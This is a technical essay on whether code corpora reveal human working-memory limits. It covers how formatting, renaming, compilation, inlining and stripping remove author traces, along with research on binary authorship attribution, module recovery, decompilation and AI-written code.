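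Boundaries like these are evidence about human groups but provide little evidence about working memory. Several designers with perfect memories would still face the problem if talking to one another were slow. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 when human programmers are compared with such a group, but it could be high when they are compared with a single designer who could write the whole program alone. A corpus with no trace of limited memory could therefore still contain evidence that the people who wrote it worked in groups and found communication slow.

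### Languages leave gaps

Some design patterns exist because a programming language lacks a feature. In 1996 Peter Norvig examined the 23 classic patterns, which their authors had illustrated mainly in C++, and judged that 16 of them became simpler or invisible in the more flexible languages Lisp and Dylan. A pattern is invisible when it is so much a part of the language that programmers do not notice it. Sullivan (2002), in *Advanced Programming Language Features for Executable Design Patterns*, lists the features that Norvig credited:

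| Feature | What it allows | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Types as values | Storing a type and passing it to a function | 6 |
| Functions as values | Storing a function and passing it to another | 4 |
| Macros | Writing code that generates other code | 2 |
| Method combination | Adding steps before or after an existing function | 2 |
| Multimethods | Choosing a function by the types of several inputs | 1 |
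| Modules | Grouping code behind an interface | 1 |

Strategy is one of the four patterns that need only functions as values. In C, a programmer can pass `discount` itself to `order_total`. Older versions of Java had no short way to pass a function, so a programmer would write something like this:

```java
interface DiscountRule {
    double apply(double total);
}

class TenPercentOff implements DiscountRule {
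    public double apply(double total) {
        return total > 100 ? total * 0.9 : total;
    }
}
```

The interface and the class exist mainly to hold one function. A designer with unlimited memory who had to use the same version of Java would probably write much the same code, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. According to the documentation for Groovy, a language related to Java, some patterns are no longer necessary in Groovy because they are built into the language.

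The figure of 16 is a rough judgement. Norvig counted a pattern if at least some of its uses became simpler, and Sullivan notes that the slides do not explain how Norvig reached the numbers. When Sullivan rewrote patterns in an extended version of the language Scheme, some disappeared, some became simpler and others hardly changed. Builder, one of the 16, looked much like the original C++ in its basic version, although multimethods helped with a more complicated use.

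The other seven patterns don't have to come from human limits either. They may solve problems that any designer would face, or a language with different features might simplify them too.

Design patterns can also show what programmers have learned from one another. Norvig described them partly as reminders and as things that experienced designers know but language manuals leave out. When thousands of unrelated projects use the same few arrangements, often with names such as `Factory` or `Visitor`, the most likely explanation is that their programmers learned from the same books and from one another. This similarity is a sign of human authors, but it comes from their common education, and someone could remove much of it by changing the names.

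### Why modules exist and how large they are

The need for change, reuse and teamwork may explain why programs have modules without explaining their size. A designer with unlimited memory might divide a program into a few huge modules, while people divide it into pieces they can understand. On this view, memory leaves its mark on the typical size. The likelihood ratio for modules of a certain size s then has two factors:

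[P(modules | H) / P(modules | N)] × [P(size s | modules, H) / P(size s | modules, N)]

Suppose the factor for having modules is only 1.1 but the factor for their size is 5. Their product is 5.5, so the size of modules can still be evidence about memory even if anyone would use modules.

If memory sets the number of functions per file, that number should stay about the same as programs grow. Some of Fernández's data fit this. KOffice had about 32,000 functions and KDE about 173,000, both in C++, but their average number of functions per file was almost the same. The Java programs fit less well. JBoss had about 55,000 functions and NetBeans about 187,000, and the average was almost twice as high in NetBeans. The differences between languages are also too large for memory alone to explain, as they are for the length of functions.

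A stable size could also come from costs that have nothing to do with memory. Imagine a machine that has to find one function among n, in a program that divides into b parts at every level. At each level it examines all b parts and pays a fixed cost k for opening the level. There are log n / log b levels, so the total cost is

(b + k) × log n / log b

The work is lowest when b(ln b − 1) = k, where ln is the natural logarithm. This condition doesn't include the program's size, n, so the best number of parts is the same for small and large programs. If opening a level takes as much work as examining 6.6 parts, the best number is seven. If it takes as much as examining 20, the best number is about 13. A machine with no memory limit could therefore end up with seven parts per level, the number that programmers often attribute to human psychology.

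*Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) reports that networks evolved to predict a chaotic system ended up within a narrow band of intermediate modularity, although modularity was not one of the goals. A narrow range of module sizes in human code therefore does not by itself show that human memory limits caused it.

It would be more useful to look for cases where limited memory and the aim of minimising connections lead to different designs. Suppose 12 variables all depend on one another. A designer who wanted to minimise connections would keep them together, because splitting them up means passing many values back and forth. A designer who could keep track of only about seven would have a reason to split them anyway, but could safely leave a long list of independent cases in one function. If human code often splits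 closely connected variables but leaves such lists whole, and machine-made code for the same tasks does not, that would be strong evidence of limited memory. Fernández's counts can't be used to test this, because they cover only lines, functions, files and folders.

The table rates each feature as evidence of limited working memory in particular.

| Feature | Rating | Main reason for the rating |
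|---|---|---|
| Division into modules | Weak | Change and connection costs can also produce modules |
| Layers | Weak | Connection costs can also produce hierarchy |
| Functions with several callers | None, or very weak | Reuse makes programs shorter |
| Functions with only one caller | Weak | Reuse does not explain them, but plans for later changes might |
| Boundaries that match teams | None | They are evidence about human groups |
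| Patterns that make up for a missing language feature | None | Any designer using that language would need them |
| Familiar pattern names and arrangements | None | They are evidence of a common education |
| A typical module size | Weak | Other costs can also favour a fixed size |
| Splitting closely connected variables at about the limit of memory, with no other benefit | Strong, if someone finds it | Connection costs would favour keeping them together |

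## Normalising and compiling the code, and what each step removes

If programmers split closely connected code to suit their memory, the evidence is in where they put the boundaries between functions. Reformatting and renaming keep those boundaries, but a compiler can remove many of them. The function `order_total` shows what is lost between source code and bare machine instructions.

### Layout, names and syntax

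Suppose a programmer began the function like this:

```c
double order_total( struct line* lines,int n )
{
```

A formatter such as clang-format turns it into the standard form:

```c
double order_total(struct line *lines, int n) {
```

This step removes nearly all the author traces in spacing, indentation and bracket placement. Horlboge and colleagues tested two attribution methods that had previously reached about 98% accuracy on similar contest code, and accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points lower in their experiment. They attribute the drop partly to removing layout and comments and partly to using only C, which is less varied than C++. Shared human traces mostly remain. For example, formatters usually keep the blank lines that separate groups of statements, and those groups may show which steps programmers think of together.

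The next step replaces the names. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SK²Decompile*, give an algorithm that swaps each function, type, field and variable name for a numbered placeholder. It keeps standard types such as `int` and library functions such as `memcpy`. Applied to the whole order program, it gives:

```c
double func3(struct type1 *var4, int var5) {
    double var3 = 0;
    for (int var6 = 0; var6 < var5; var6++)
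        var3 = var3 + func1(var4[var6].field1, var4[var6].field2);
    return func2(var3);
}
```

Replacing names with placeholders removes references to prices and quantities, along with programmers' naming habits. But the algorithm gives a name the same placeholder wherever it occurs. The variable `total` becomes `var3` in `discount` as well, so a reader can tell that the programmer used the same name in both functions. Restarting the variable numbering in each function would remove this information.

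A parser can then turn the code into a syntax tree, in which each node is a construct and its branches are the parts of that construct. The addition in the loop becomes:

```
Assign
├─ var3
└─ Add
   ├─ var3
   └─ Call func1
      ├─ field1 of var4[var6]
      └─ field2 of var4[var6]
```

The tree omits comments, blank lines and unneeded brackets. It still records the choice of `for` over `while`, the order of the two sides of an addition, and the division into three functions. Canonicalisation rewrites code into a standard form so that different ways of writing the same thing look alike. It can remove some of these choices, for example by turning every `for` into a `while`.

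Regenerating code from a tree can leave even the author's name in place. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, examined Python files regenerated this way. The comments were gone, but lines that set `__author__` to somebody's name remained, because Python treats them as ordinary assignments.

### Compiling without optimisation

LLVM is a widely used set of compiler tools, and Clang is the part that reads C. Without optimisation, Clang translates the same addition into LLVM's intermediate representation roughly as follows. The omitted lines fetch the price and quantity.

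```llvm
%12 = load double, ptr %5
...
%25 = call double @func1(double %18, i32 %24)
%26 = fadd double %12, %25
store double %26, ptr %5
```

The program fetches the running total from the memory location `%5`, calls `func1`, adds the result and stores the new total. A `for` loop now looks almost the same as the equivalent `while` loop, which removes some author traces, but most shared human traces remain. All three functions are still there, and each variable has its own memory location, so a reader can count how many variables the programmer used.

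According to the GCC manual page *3.12 Options That Control Optimization*, most optimisations stay off at the lowest level, `-O0`, even if the user requests them individually. Adding an inlining option to an unoptimised build is therefore not enough to remove function boundaries.

### Optimising and inlining

Inlining replaces a call with the body of the function that it calls. After optimisation, the loop in `order_total` multiplies the price by the quantity itself:

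```llvm
%14 = sitofp i32 %13 to double
%15 = fmul double %12, %14
%16 = fadd double %10, %15
```

The first line converts the quantity to the same number format as the price. The code from `discount` comes after the loop:

```llvm
%21 = fcmp ogt double %20, 1.000000e+02
%22 = fmul double %20, 0x3FECCCCCCCCCCCCD
%23 = select i1 %21, double %22, double %20
```

These lines compare the total with 100, multiply it by 0.9 (the long hexadecimal number) and select one of the two values, so the `if` no longer causes a jump. The version of `order_total` that did everything in one function compiles to essentially the same instructions, so the body of `order_total` no longer shows whether the programmer split the work into separate functions.

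Compiling also removes other traces that human programmers share. LLVM puts the constant second in an addition whether the programmer wrote `i + 1` or `1 + i`, which removes evidence of the preference that Casalnuovo and colleagues measured. The running total no longer needs its own memory location, which makes the programmer's variables harder to count.

### How a compiler chooses what to inline

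*A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm et al., 2025) traces how LLVM decides whether to inline a function call. LLVM first rules out some calls, including calls a function makes to itself, calls whose target is unknown until the program runs, and calls to functions that accept a varying number of inputs. It then estimates a cost for each remaining call and inlines the function if the cost is below a threshold. The starting threshold is 5 when the user asks for the smallest possible program, 225 at the common setting `-O2`, and 250 at `-O3`.

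LLVM usually adds 5 to the cost for each instruction that would remain after inlining, and a penalty of 25 for each call inside the function. A function of about 45 simple instructions is therefore near the limit at `-O2`. `line_total` needs only a conversion and a multiplication, so it is well below that limit.

If a function is private to its file (`static` in C) and has only one remaining call, its inlining cost starts at −15,000, so the compiler can merge even a function of about 3,000 instructions into its caller. This helps with cleaning because functions with a single caller are better evidence of human readers than shared functions are.

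### Why large programs keep most of their functions

LLVM works from the bottom of the call structure upwards, so functions grow as they absorb others. Suppose each function has a size of 120 on its own, and each one above the lowest level calls two others. The lowest functions are below the threshold of 225, so LLVM merges them into their callers, which grow to 120 + 2 × 120 = 360. Those callers are then too large to merge into the functions above them.

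*1-to-1 or 1-to-n?* (Jia, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that GCC ranks possible inlinings by expected benefit and stops when the total cost reaches a limit. GCC also limits how much a large function can grow. For example, a setting of 100 lets such a function double in size, according to *29.1 General Parameters*, a page from a copy of the GCC manual. Both compilers normally handle one file at a time, so they cannot inline a function whose body is in another file.

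In the programs that Abusabha and colleagues compiled, LLVM inlined on average about 33% of a program's functions at least once at each of `-O1`, `-O2` and `-O3`. The highest share in any program was 67%. Coreutils, a collection of standard command-line tools, had 2,070 functions before optimisation. At `-O3`, LLVM inlined 1,183 of them, but only 997 disappeared. The other 186 also remained as separate functions, mainly because code in other files might have needed them.

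The order program has the same problem. `line_total` and `discount` are not private to their file, so the compiler keeps both after copying them into `order_total`. Anyone who looks at the whole file can still see the original three functions.

Jia and colleagues measured the share of compiled functions that contain code from another function. In 51 software packages, this share rose from 2.7% without optimisation to 39.3% at `-O3`. In the release version of the Chromium web browser, it was 57.9%. These figures are higher partly because the measure is different. One small function can end up inside hundreds of others, and each of those is counted.

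### Optimising the whole program

Link-time optimisation waits until all the files are together before making some of its decisions. Suppose the shop's printing code is in another file and displays the price with the library function `printf`. After whole-program optimisation, the calculation can lead straight into the printing:

```llvm
@.str = private constant [12 x i8] c"Total %.2f\0A\00"
...
%41 = call i32 (ptr, ...) @printf(ptr @.str, double %40)
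```

The value `%40` is the discounted total. The pricing and printing modules have merged at this point, and the compiler can delete the spare copies of `line_total` and `discount` because it can verify that nothing else calls them. The message, the library call and the two-decimal format remain.

With link-time optimisation at `-O3`, Jia and colleagues found inlined code in more than 70% of the compiled functions in Coreutils. Abusabha and colleagues raised LLVM's inlining threshold from 225 to 200,000. This inlined 79.64% of the functions in Coreutils, and about two-thirds of them disappeared. They report that these settings worked for three packages, all collections of fairly small tools, so a large program might keep more of its functions.

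Even with a huge inlining threshold, LLVM will not inline the calls it rules out from the start. If a shop's code passes the discount rule to `order_total` as a value, as in the Strategy pattern, the compiler may be unable to tell which function will run, in which case the boundary between the two functions survives.

### Stripping the names

The last step produces a stripped binary, a compiled program without function names or debugging information. The loop in `order_total` might now look like this, with the address of each instruction on the left:

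```asm
1150:  cvtsi2sd xmm1, dword ptr [rdi+8]
1155:  mulsd    xmm1, qword ptr [rdi]
1159:  addsd    xmm0, xmm1
115d:  add      rdi, 16
1161:  dec      eax
1163:  jne      1150
```

The processor converts the quantity, multiplies it by the price, adds the result to the total and moves 16 bytes ahead to the next line of the order. The data layout is still visible, because a C compiler must store the price and quantity in the order the programmer declared them.

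*The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) lists variable types, function boundaries and control structures among the things that compilation discards. Mostly, these are still present in the compiled program but no longer labelled. The program still contains the loop, for example, and a function that the compiler did not inline still has a starting point. Experiments have to establish how well software can find these boundaries again or identify who wrote the code.

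Stripping removes little if someone has already replaced the names with placeholders. It also leaves text strings and the names of functions in shared libraries, which the program needs to run. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI models were much better at naming and summarising compiled functions when more of these strings and names remained.

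Jia and colleagues describe a tool that finds copied open-source code in binaries by matching strings, whole numbers and control flow. It can work only because compilers preserve much of this information. Bugs also survive compilation. In one version of Linux, the compiler merged the function `scm_send`, which contained a security flaw, into `netlink_sendmsg`, which then contained the flaw too.

A stripped and heavily inlined binary can still contain traces of its individual author, such as a preference for certain library functions, and traces common to human programmers, such as round numbers and forgotten steps.

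### What a model loses by training on compiled code

Parra's collection includes 2.8 million C functions in three forms, which makes it possible to compare what is lost in each. Two of the forms are assembly, a readable listing of the processor's instructions, and machine code, which gives the same instructions as pairs of hexadecimal digits.

| Form | Average tokens per function | Share of entries that are unique | Share longer than 1,024 tokens |
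|---|---|---|---|
| C source | About 210 | 100% | 2.4% |
| Assembly | About 790 | 96% | 20.7% |
| Machine code | About 390 | 73% | 8.1% |

A fixed amount of training covers far fewer functions as assembly than as source. Training for Parra's models covered the C collection about once but only about a third of the assembly. The compiler apparently did not optimise the code, so these figures do not include any extra length from inlining.

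The duplicates in the machine code show that compilation merges different ways of writing the same thing. Some may instead appear because these files leave out the addresses of called functions, which can make calls to different functions look alike.

Longer code can also be harder for a model to understand. *OASIF* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on assembly. It scored 4.08 overall on the shortest group of samples and 3.52 on the longest. Further training raised these scores to 4.75 and 4.10 but did not close the gap. Part of the gap may come from the trained system's design, which compresses each piece of assembly into a single token.

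Models can learn a lot from compiled code. *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization* (2026) reports that Meta trained LLM Compiler on 546 billion tokens of LLVM's intermediate representation and assembly. *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (2026) describes a model trained to translate GCC's intermediate representation into LLVM's. This model beat the strongest general-purpose model by up to 44 percentage points.

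In *QiMeng-NeuComBack*, Fang, Wen and colleagues (2025) had AI models translate LLVM's intermediate representation into assembly. The models improved their prompts by analysing their own corrections, which raised the share of correct programs from 44% to 64% (16 programs) on one type of processor. Fourteen of those 16 ran faster than the versions Clang produced at `-O3`. Newer models would probably do better.

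These results don't show how capable a model would be if it had trained on only compiled code. LLM Compiler started from a model already trained on ordinary source code and human writing, and *C-ing Clearly* (2025) also uses a model's knowledge of C to teach it assembly. A model without that background might have trouble learning what programs are for, and it could not write source code for people to inspect.

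Parra trained small models from scratch on each form and compared their internal activity with recordings of brain activity in people reading or listening to English. On average, the models trained on code matched the recordings about as well as untrained models did. Models trained on machine code were not consistently worse matches than those trained on C. We can learn little about cleaning from this, since a model could learn how much code a programmer can follow without processing English sentences as a brain does.

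### Choosing how far to go

The best choice depends on which traces matter most.

| Choice | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed source | Removes names and layout cheaply | Keeps every function boundary |
| Unoptimised intermediate representation | Removes a few habits of syntax | Longer text for little benefit |
| Optimisation at `-O2` | Merges many small functions | The model does not learn a source language |
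| Whole-program optimisation | Merges code across modules | Compilation takes more time and memory |
| Whole-program optimisation with a very high threshold | Removes most functions in some small programs | Very long functions, repeated code and failed builds |
| Stripped machine code | Removes labels for types and functions | Ties the model to one kind of processor |

The best starting point is probably whole-program optimisation at an ordinary inlining threshold, with the result kept as intermediate representation. Machine code is harder to learn from, and compiling to it removes little more once the names are gone. LLVM also offers a lighter form of link-time optimisation that needs less memory because it works from summaries of the files, but it usually inlines less than the full version.

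Flattening the call graph, which means inlining as many calls as possible, makes sense mainly for someone worried about function size. A programmer can request it for one function with the attribute `flatten`. Flattening copies shared code into every caller, so the model spends more of its training on repetition and sees fewer examples of useful functions. Running one of LLVM's outlining tools afterwards could reduce the repetition. These tools save space by moving repeated instructions into new functions, so the new function boundaries would depend on where code repeats instead of on what a reader can understand.

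Flattening can make existing software less accurate without removing the information. Abusabha and colleagues trained six malware detectors on ordinary samples and tested them on malware recompiled with extreme inlining. The detectors' average accuracy fell from 98% to 77%. Unlike those detectors, a model trained on a flattened corpus would have millions of examples from which to learn what flattened human code looks like.

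### Signs that the cleaning has failed

Compiled code can show how it was compiled. Parra's dataset does not record the compiler settings, but the assembly contains evidence of them. Functions begin by copying their inputs into memory, which is typical of unoptimised code. Function names also remained in 1,992 of the 1,993 assembly samples that Parra checked.

Compiler fingerprints like these matter most in a comparison. If the human-written programs were compiled with GCC and the contrast set with Clang, a classifier could separate them perfectly without detecting anything human. All the code should be compiled with the same version of the same compiler and the same settings. Using each project's normal build process would also leave a trace of who made it, because projects often choose their own settings.

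Files of LLVM's intermediate representation usually begin with the name of the source file:

```llvm
source_filename = "/home/maria/shop/pricing.c"
```

This line reveals a possible author and a module. The compiled program can also contain file names. C's `assert` macro, which stops a program if a condition is false, stores the file name, function name and text of the condition. Building the program with assertions turned off removes them. Ubuntu's GCC manual page lists an option, `-ffile-prefix-map`, that replaces the beginning of stored paths. It would hide `/home/maria` but leave `pricing.c`.

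Programmers' instructions to the compiler are easy to overlook. A programmer can mark a function `noinline` to keep it separate or `always_inline` to merge it into its callers, and LLVM's intermediate representation records these marks. `noinline` also stops the compiler from removing the function boundary the programmer chose. Both marks should therefore be removed before compilation unless the program depends on them.

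LLVM can report every call it inlined and, with the option `-Rpass-missed=inline`, every call it did not inline and why. Anyone cleaning the code also needs a count of the functions in the finished program, because a function can remain there even after every call to it has been inlined.

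## Checking what can be recovered from compiled programs

Counting the functions in a compiled program shows how many boundaries the compiler kept, but not how much a reader could work out from the rest of the file. Security researchers study this for purposes such as tracing who wrote a piece of malware or learning what it does without its source code. Compilation preserves at least as much as they recover, and a more capable reader might recover more.

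### Identifying authors from binaries

In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2018), Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues tried to identify who wrote compiled C++ programs from Google's Code Jam contest. They took nine programs from each of 100 programmers, trained a random forest on eight of each person's programs, and tested it on the ninth.

Two disassemblers, ndisasm and radare2, turned the bytes of each binary into readable instructions, and the decompiler Hex-Rays turned the binary into C-like code. The researchers extracted about 705,000 features, such as short sequences of instructions, from this output and kept the 53 that best distinguished the programmers.

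The classifier named the right author 96% of the time among 100 candidates and 83% of the time among 600. With GCC's optimisations turned on, it was still right 89% to 93% of the time among 100 candidates. Stripping unoptimised programs lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. For 50 programmers on GitHub, whose files may contain other people's code, accuracy was 65%.

*Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the experiment with the original software. The original programs were private, so the researchers used new ones from the same contest. Accuracy was about 63% among 100 programmers and 82% among 20, compared with 96% and 99% in the original study. It also varied with the programmers chosen, from 70% to 89% across different groups of 20.

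They then examined what the classifier relied on. Of the 53 features Caliskan and colleagues used, 35 came from ndisasm, a disassembler that treats every byte in a file as part of an instruction, even if the byte belongs to a message or a number. For example, the byte 90 in hexadecimal is the instruction to do nothing, so a constant containing that byte looks partly like code. Caliskan and colleagues knew about this problem but thought a statistical classifier might tolerate it.

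Ali and colleagues looked at the most influential features for ten authors, five from one of their best models and five from one of their worst. Of the 33 features from ndisasm, 29 came from bytes that were not code. Six of these were source file names, which the compiler stores in the binary. The file names included the contestants' usernames, so the classifier's input identified the author.

Next, the researchers gave ndisasm only the part of each file that holds code. The table shows the accuracy for 20 authors, where guessing would be right 5% of the time.

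| Optimisation | Whole file | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 68.2% |
| `-O1` | 80.7% | 57.4% |
| `-O2` | 79.1% | 54.2% |
| `-O3` | 80.1% | 54.0% |
| For small size | 80.2% | 56.2% |

Optimisation made almost no difference to accuracy on whole files, probably because it does not change messages or file names. With only the code, `-O2` lowered accuracy by 14 points.

Names contributed somewhat even to the lower figures, because the change applied only to ndisasm. The other disassembler still listed the library functions each program called, and several influential features involved one of them, `scanf`, which reads input. A preference for `scanf` does carry information about the author, but it is closer to vocabulary than to how someone organises code.

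Part of the original claim holds. Even after heavy optimisation, attribution among 20 programmers was 54% accurate, almost eleven times the accuracy of guessing. Every correctly attributed program is also not k-anonymous, because one candidate has the highest confidence. Ali and colleagues cite separate work by Xiaozhu Meng, who attributed single stretches of optimised code to one of 282 programmers with 52% accuracy.

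The claim of near-certain identification looks much weaker. Some of the gap between the two studies may come from the different programs, or from a feature-selection step missing from the published software. But contest data probably make identification look easier in both studies, since contestants often copy their own snippets between programs. Both studies also stripped only unoptimised programs. Someone cleaning a corpus would strip the programs, optimise them and remove the data that identifies people, and neither study tested that combination.

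### Finding the modules again

Attribution tests detect only what differs between authors. Reverse engineering (working out a program's structure from its binary) provides evidence about the ways of organising code that programmers share.

The first step is to find where each function starts and ends. *XDA* (2020) describes this as one of the hardest parts of reading a stripped binary, because the list of functions is gone and optimisation removes the instructions that usually open a function. Once a tool has found a function, stripping may hide little of what is inside. *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023) shows a short networking function decompiled before and after stripping. Stripping changed the function's name from `rtp_sess_ssrc` to `FUN_00100d30` but left its `if` and `else` the same.

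Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *BinXSight*, describe a tool that also groups functions into modules. It starts with the functions that the decompiler Ghidra finds and connects them in four ways:

- It connects two functions if one calls the other.
- It connects functions to the stored data they use, which links functions that share data.
- It connects functions whose code an AI model rates as similar.
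- It connects functions that are next to each other in the binary.

The order of functions is informative because compilers normally handle one source file at a time, so functions from the same file stay together. If the shop's pricing and printing code are in separate files, the binary will usually contain the remaining pricing functions in one stretch and the printing functions in another. The tool also tries to recognise code from known libraries, and it does not connect a library function to a neighbouring function from the program's own code.

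Similarity between functions helps group them when their calls are misleading. In the malware Mirai, one function launches many kinds of network attack, but each attack function has more connections to its own helpers than to the launcher. Grouping functions by calls alone therefore separates the launcher from the attacks. Linking the attack functions by similarity puts them in the same group.

BinXSight then searches for a grouping with a high Q. This is the modularity score calculated earlier for the shop's six functions, adapted to connections that have a direction. BinXSight splits any group too large for a language model to read at once. Finally, GPT-5.4 describes the groups that seem most important and combines the descriptions into a summary of the program.

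Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 110 stripped binaries, which had about 3,400 functions on average. They scored how similar each summary was in meaning to an expert-checked reference, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Describing each function separately | 0.469 |
| Giving the model ungrouped code | 0.498 |
| Grouping by calls alone | 0.562 |
| Grouping with DeLink, a tool that recovers source files | 0.564 |
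| Grouping with all four kinds of connection | 0.614 |

In a separate test, 27 reverse engineers and security researchers gave BinXSight's summaries average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 on five questions. The best competing summaries scored between 3.9 and 4.5. Compiler optimisation made little difference to the average similarity, which stayed between 0.604 and 0.617 for 40 projects compiled at four levels from `-O0` to `-O3`.

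These results measure the quality of summaries, and the study doesn't check whether the groups match the programmers' modules. Any sensible grouping might help a language model describe a long program. GPT-5.4 may also have recognised some well-known programs, such as `curl`, or inferred their purpose from messages in the binary. The group sizes aren't evidence about the original modules either, because the tool keeps dividing groups until each has no more than about 50 to 100 functions, a limit set by how much text the model can read.

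Arasteh, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Trim My View*, measured module recovery directly. They rebuilt an older method, BCD, which uses only calls, shared data and the order of functions, and applied it to stripped control software for four robotic vehicles. Across 467 modules, its F1 scores were between 0.71 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines precision, the share of a tool's results that are correct, with recall, the share of correct results that it finds. All four programs came from the ArduPilot project, so the four tests are not independent. The results still show that a fairly simple method can recover much of a program's division into modules.

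Someone cleaning a corpus could easily remove one of these clues by shuffling each program's functions, which normally doesn't change what the program does, but calls and shared data would remain. Whole-program optimisation might remove more by merging functions from different files, but Liu and colleagues did not test it separately.

### Decompilation with language models

Decompilers are meant to turn compiled programs back into source code. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 405 studies and found that researchers still mostly use hand-written rules to rebuild loops and branches. They use machine learning mainly to guess names, tidy up a decompiler's output, or translate a binary into source code in one step.

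*Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) gives the example of a function that creates an image, whose inputs were originally named `pb`, `w` and `h`. After stripping and decompilation they were `a1`, `a2` and `a3`, and a model renamed them `img`, `w` and `h`. Two of these guesses match the original names, which were no longer in the binary. The code shows how the function uses each value, but the model must have learned from human code that programmers call a width `w`.

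Language models can also produce code that looks convincing but does the wrong thing. *PCodeTrans* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier tools that use models to improve decompiled code, including SK²Decompile, whose renaming algorithm appeared above. At most 48.29% of the results behaved like the original functions.

Their own tool compiles each repaired function, swaps it into the original program, and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, the tool compares the values in the two versions as they run and gives the differences to the model for another attempt. On two collections of standard tools, more than 99.5% of functions then passed, or more than 96% when the binaries were stripped. Passing shows that a function does the same thing in those tests, but the original programmer may have written it quite differently.

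### Reconstructing the source code of games

Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of video games use a stricter standard, called matching decompilation. They write code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original game, usually with the same compiler. Matching took years for many games, and in 2024 Luke Street created decomp.dev to track how much of each game had been matched.

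Street announced in October 2026 that the site would close. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* describes how quickly AI had changed the work. Earlier that year, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 already seemed familiar with the hobbyists' tools, but they were expensive to use and people had to clean up much of their code. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra were cheaper, could work for longer and wrote more natural code.

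GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports that Street accepted that AI could speed up decompilation if people guided it and reviewed the results. Street objected to people who copied unfinished projects, completed them with AI against the original team's wishes, or rushed to release versions for modern computers. Some of those versions use static recompilation, which translates a game's machine code automatically and never produces readable source code. A playable copy therefore doesn't prove that anyone has recovered how the game was written.

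An exact match is much better evidence, but many different source programs can compile to the same machine code. According to Tom's Hardware, models working without guidance can produce a perfect match that would not pass as the original developers' work. Some correct details may also come from outside the binary. *Le site « decomp.dev » dédié à la rétro-ingénierie des jeux* quotes Street as saying AI tools had become better at searching other resources for names and debugging information.

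### What comes from the binary and what comes from the model

Suppose b is a binary and s is a source program that compiles to it. Before seeing the binary, a model gives s a probability P(s) based on the code it has learned from. After seeing the binary, the probability should be

P(s | b) = P(s) / Σ P(s′)

The sum is over every source program s′ that compiles to b. The binary determines which programs are included, but the choice among them depends only on the model's prior.

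Suppose the three-function and single-function versions of the order program compile to the same binary after inlining, and are the only two candidates for its source. If people write the three-function version four times as often, a well-calibrated model will give it a probability of 80%, whichever version the programmer wrote. A separate `discount` function in the model's output would then be evidence about its training data, not about this binary.

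The same problem affects one of Caliskan and colleagues' arguments that style survives compilation. They used decompiled code to predict 150 features of the original source code, such as how often certain constructs appeared. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the decompiled code scored 0.35 and the predictions scored 0.81. But predictions close to the average program might also score well. When the researchers checked how well the predictions tracked differences between programs, the average correlation was only 0.32. Much of the apparent recovery could therefore have come from what the programs had in common.

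Decompilers that use hand-written rules also add structure. Abusabha and Hwang describe one that rearranges code to reduce the number of `goto` statements, and another system that searches for a match by recombining pieces of human-written source code. Neat loops in such output are weak evidence that the original had them, so it is safer to measure the binary's own control-flow graph.

BinXSight takes calls, shared data and the order of functions from the binary, but it also suggests function names by searching 57 million functions from published source code. Without these suggestions, its average similarity fell from 0.614 to 0.581. BCD uses no names and no model of how people write, so its results are cleaner evidence of what compilation preserves.

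To test where the function boundaries in decompiled code come from, someone could move a program's boundaries at random, compile the original and the altered version with inlining turned off, and decompile both. The boundaries come from the binary if they also move in the output, and from the decompiler or its training if the output returns to the usual human arrangement.

A model trained only on compiled code could not learn about boundaries that left no trace in any binary. But a decompiler trained on human source code might put those boundaries back, so using one to judge a cleaned corpus could make the corpus look less clean than it is.

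### Author traces and shared traces after compilation

The failed replication weakens the evidence that compiled programs keep traces of their individual authors, but it doesn't show that compilation removes the traces human authors share. Even if compilation adds so much random noise that one program reveals little about its author, the noise averages out over a large corpus, as it does in the coin-flip survey. A large corpus could therefore show what is typical of its authors even if identifying any one of them is fairly hard.

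The evidence for shared traces has a different gap. Arasteh and colleagues show that much of a program's organisation survives compilation, but they worked with software that people wrote. Modules alone are weak evidence of human limits, so someone would also have to use the same method to recover modules from a contrast set of programs that people didn't write, then compare their sizes and boundaries with those in human code.

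## Replacing human code with code written by AI models

Instead of cleaning human code, someone could discard it and have an AI model write a new corpus. AI models already write a large share of new software. A model does not depend on human working memory, so its code might lack the small functions and shallow nesting that help people read. Two large comparisons of AI-written and human-written functions seem to support this, and a third seems to contradict it.

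### Functions written from a short description

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares about 507,000 Python and Java functions from public projects with versions of each by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The models wrote their versions from the function's docstring, a short description by its programmer, and in most cases from its name and inputs too. The human Python functions averaged 12.7 lines, and the models' averaged 4.5 to 6.9. In Java, the human functions averaged 13.4 lines and the models' averaged 6.1 to 8.4.

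The same three researchers, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, later added C, for a total of 787,562 functions. Their paper *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports the averages below. Halstead volume is the number of symbols in a function multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct symbols.

| Average per function | Python, human | Python, AI | Java, human | Java, AI | C, human | C, AI |
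|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 12.8 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| McCabe's score | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
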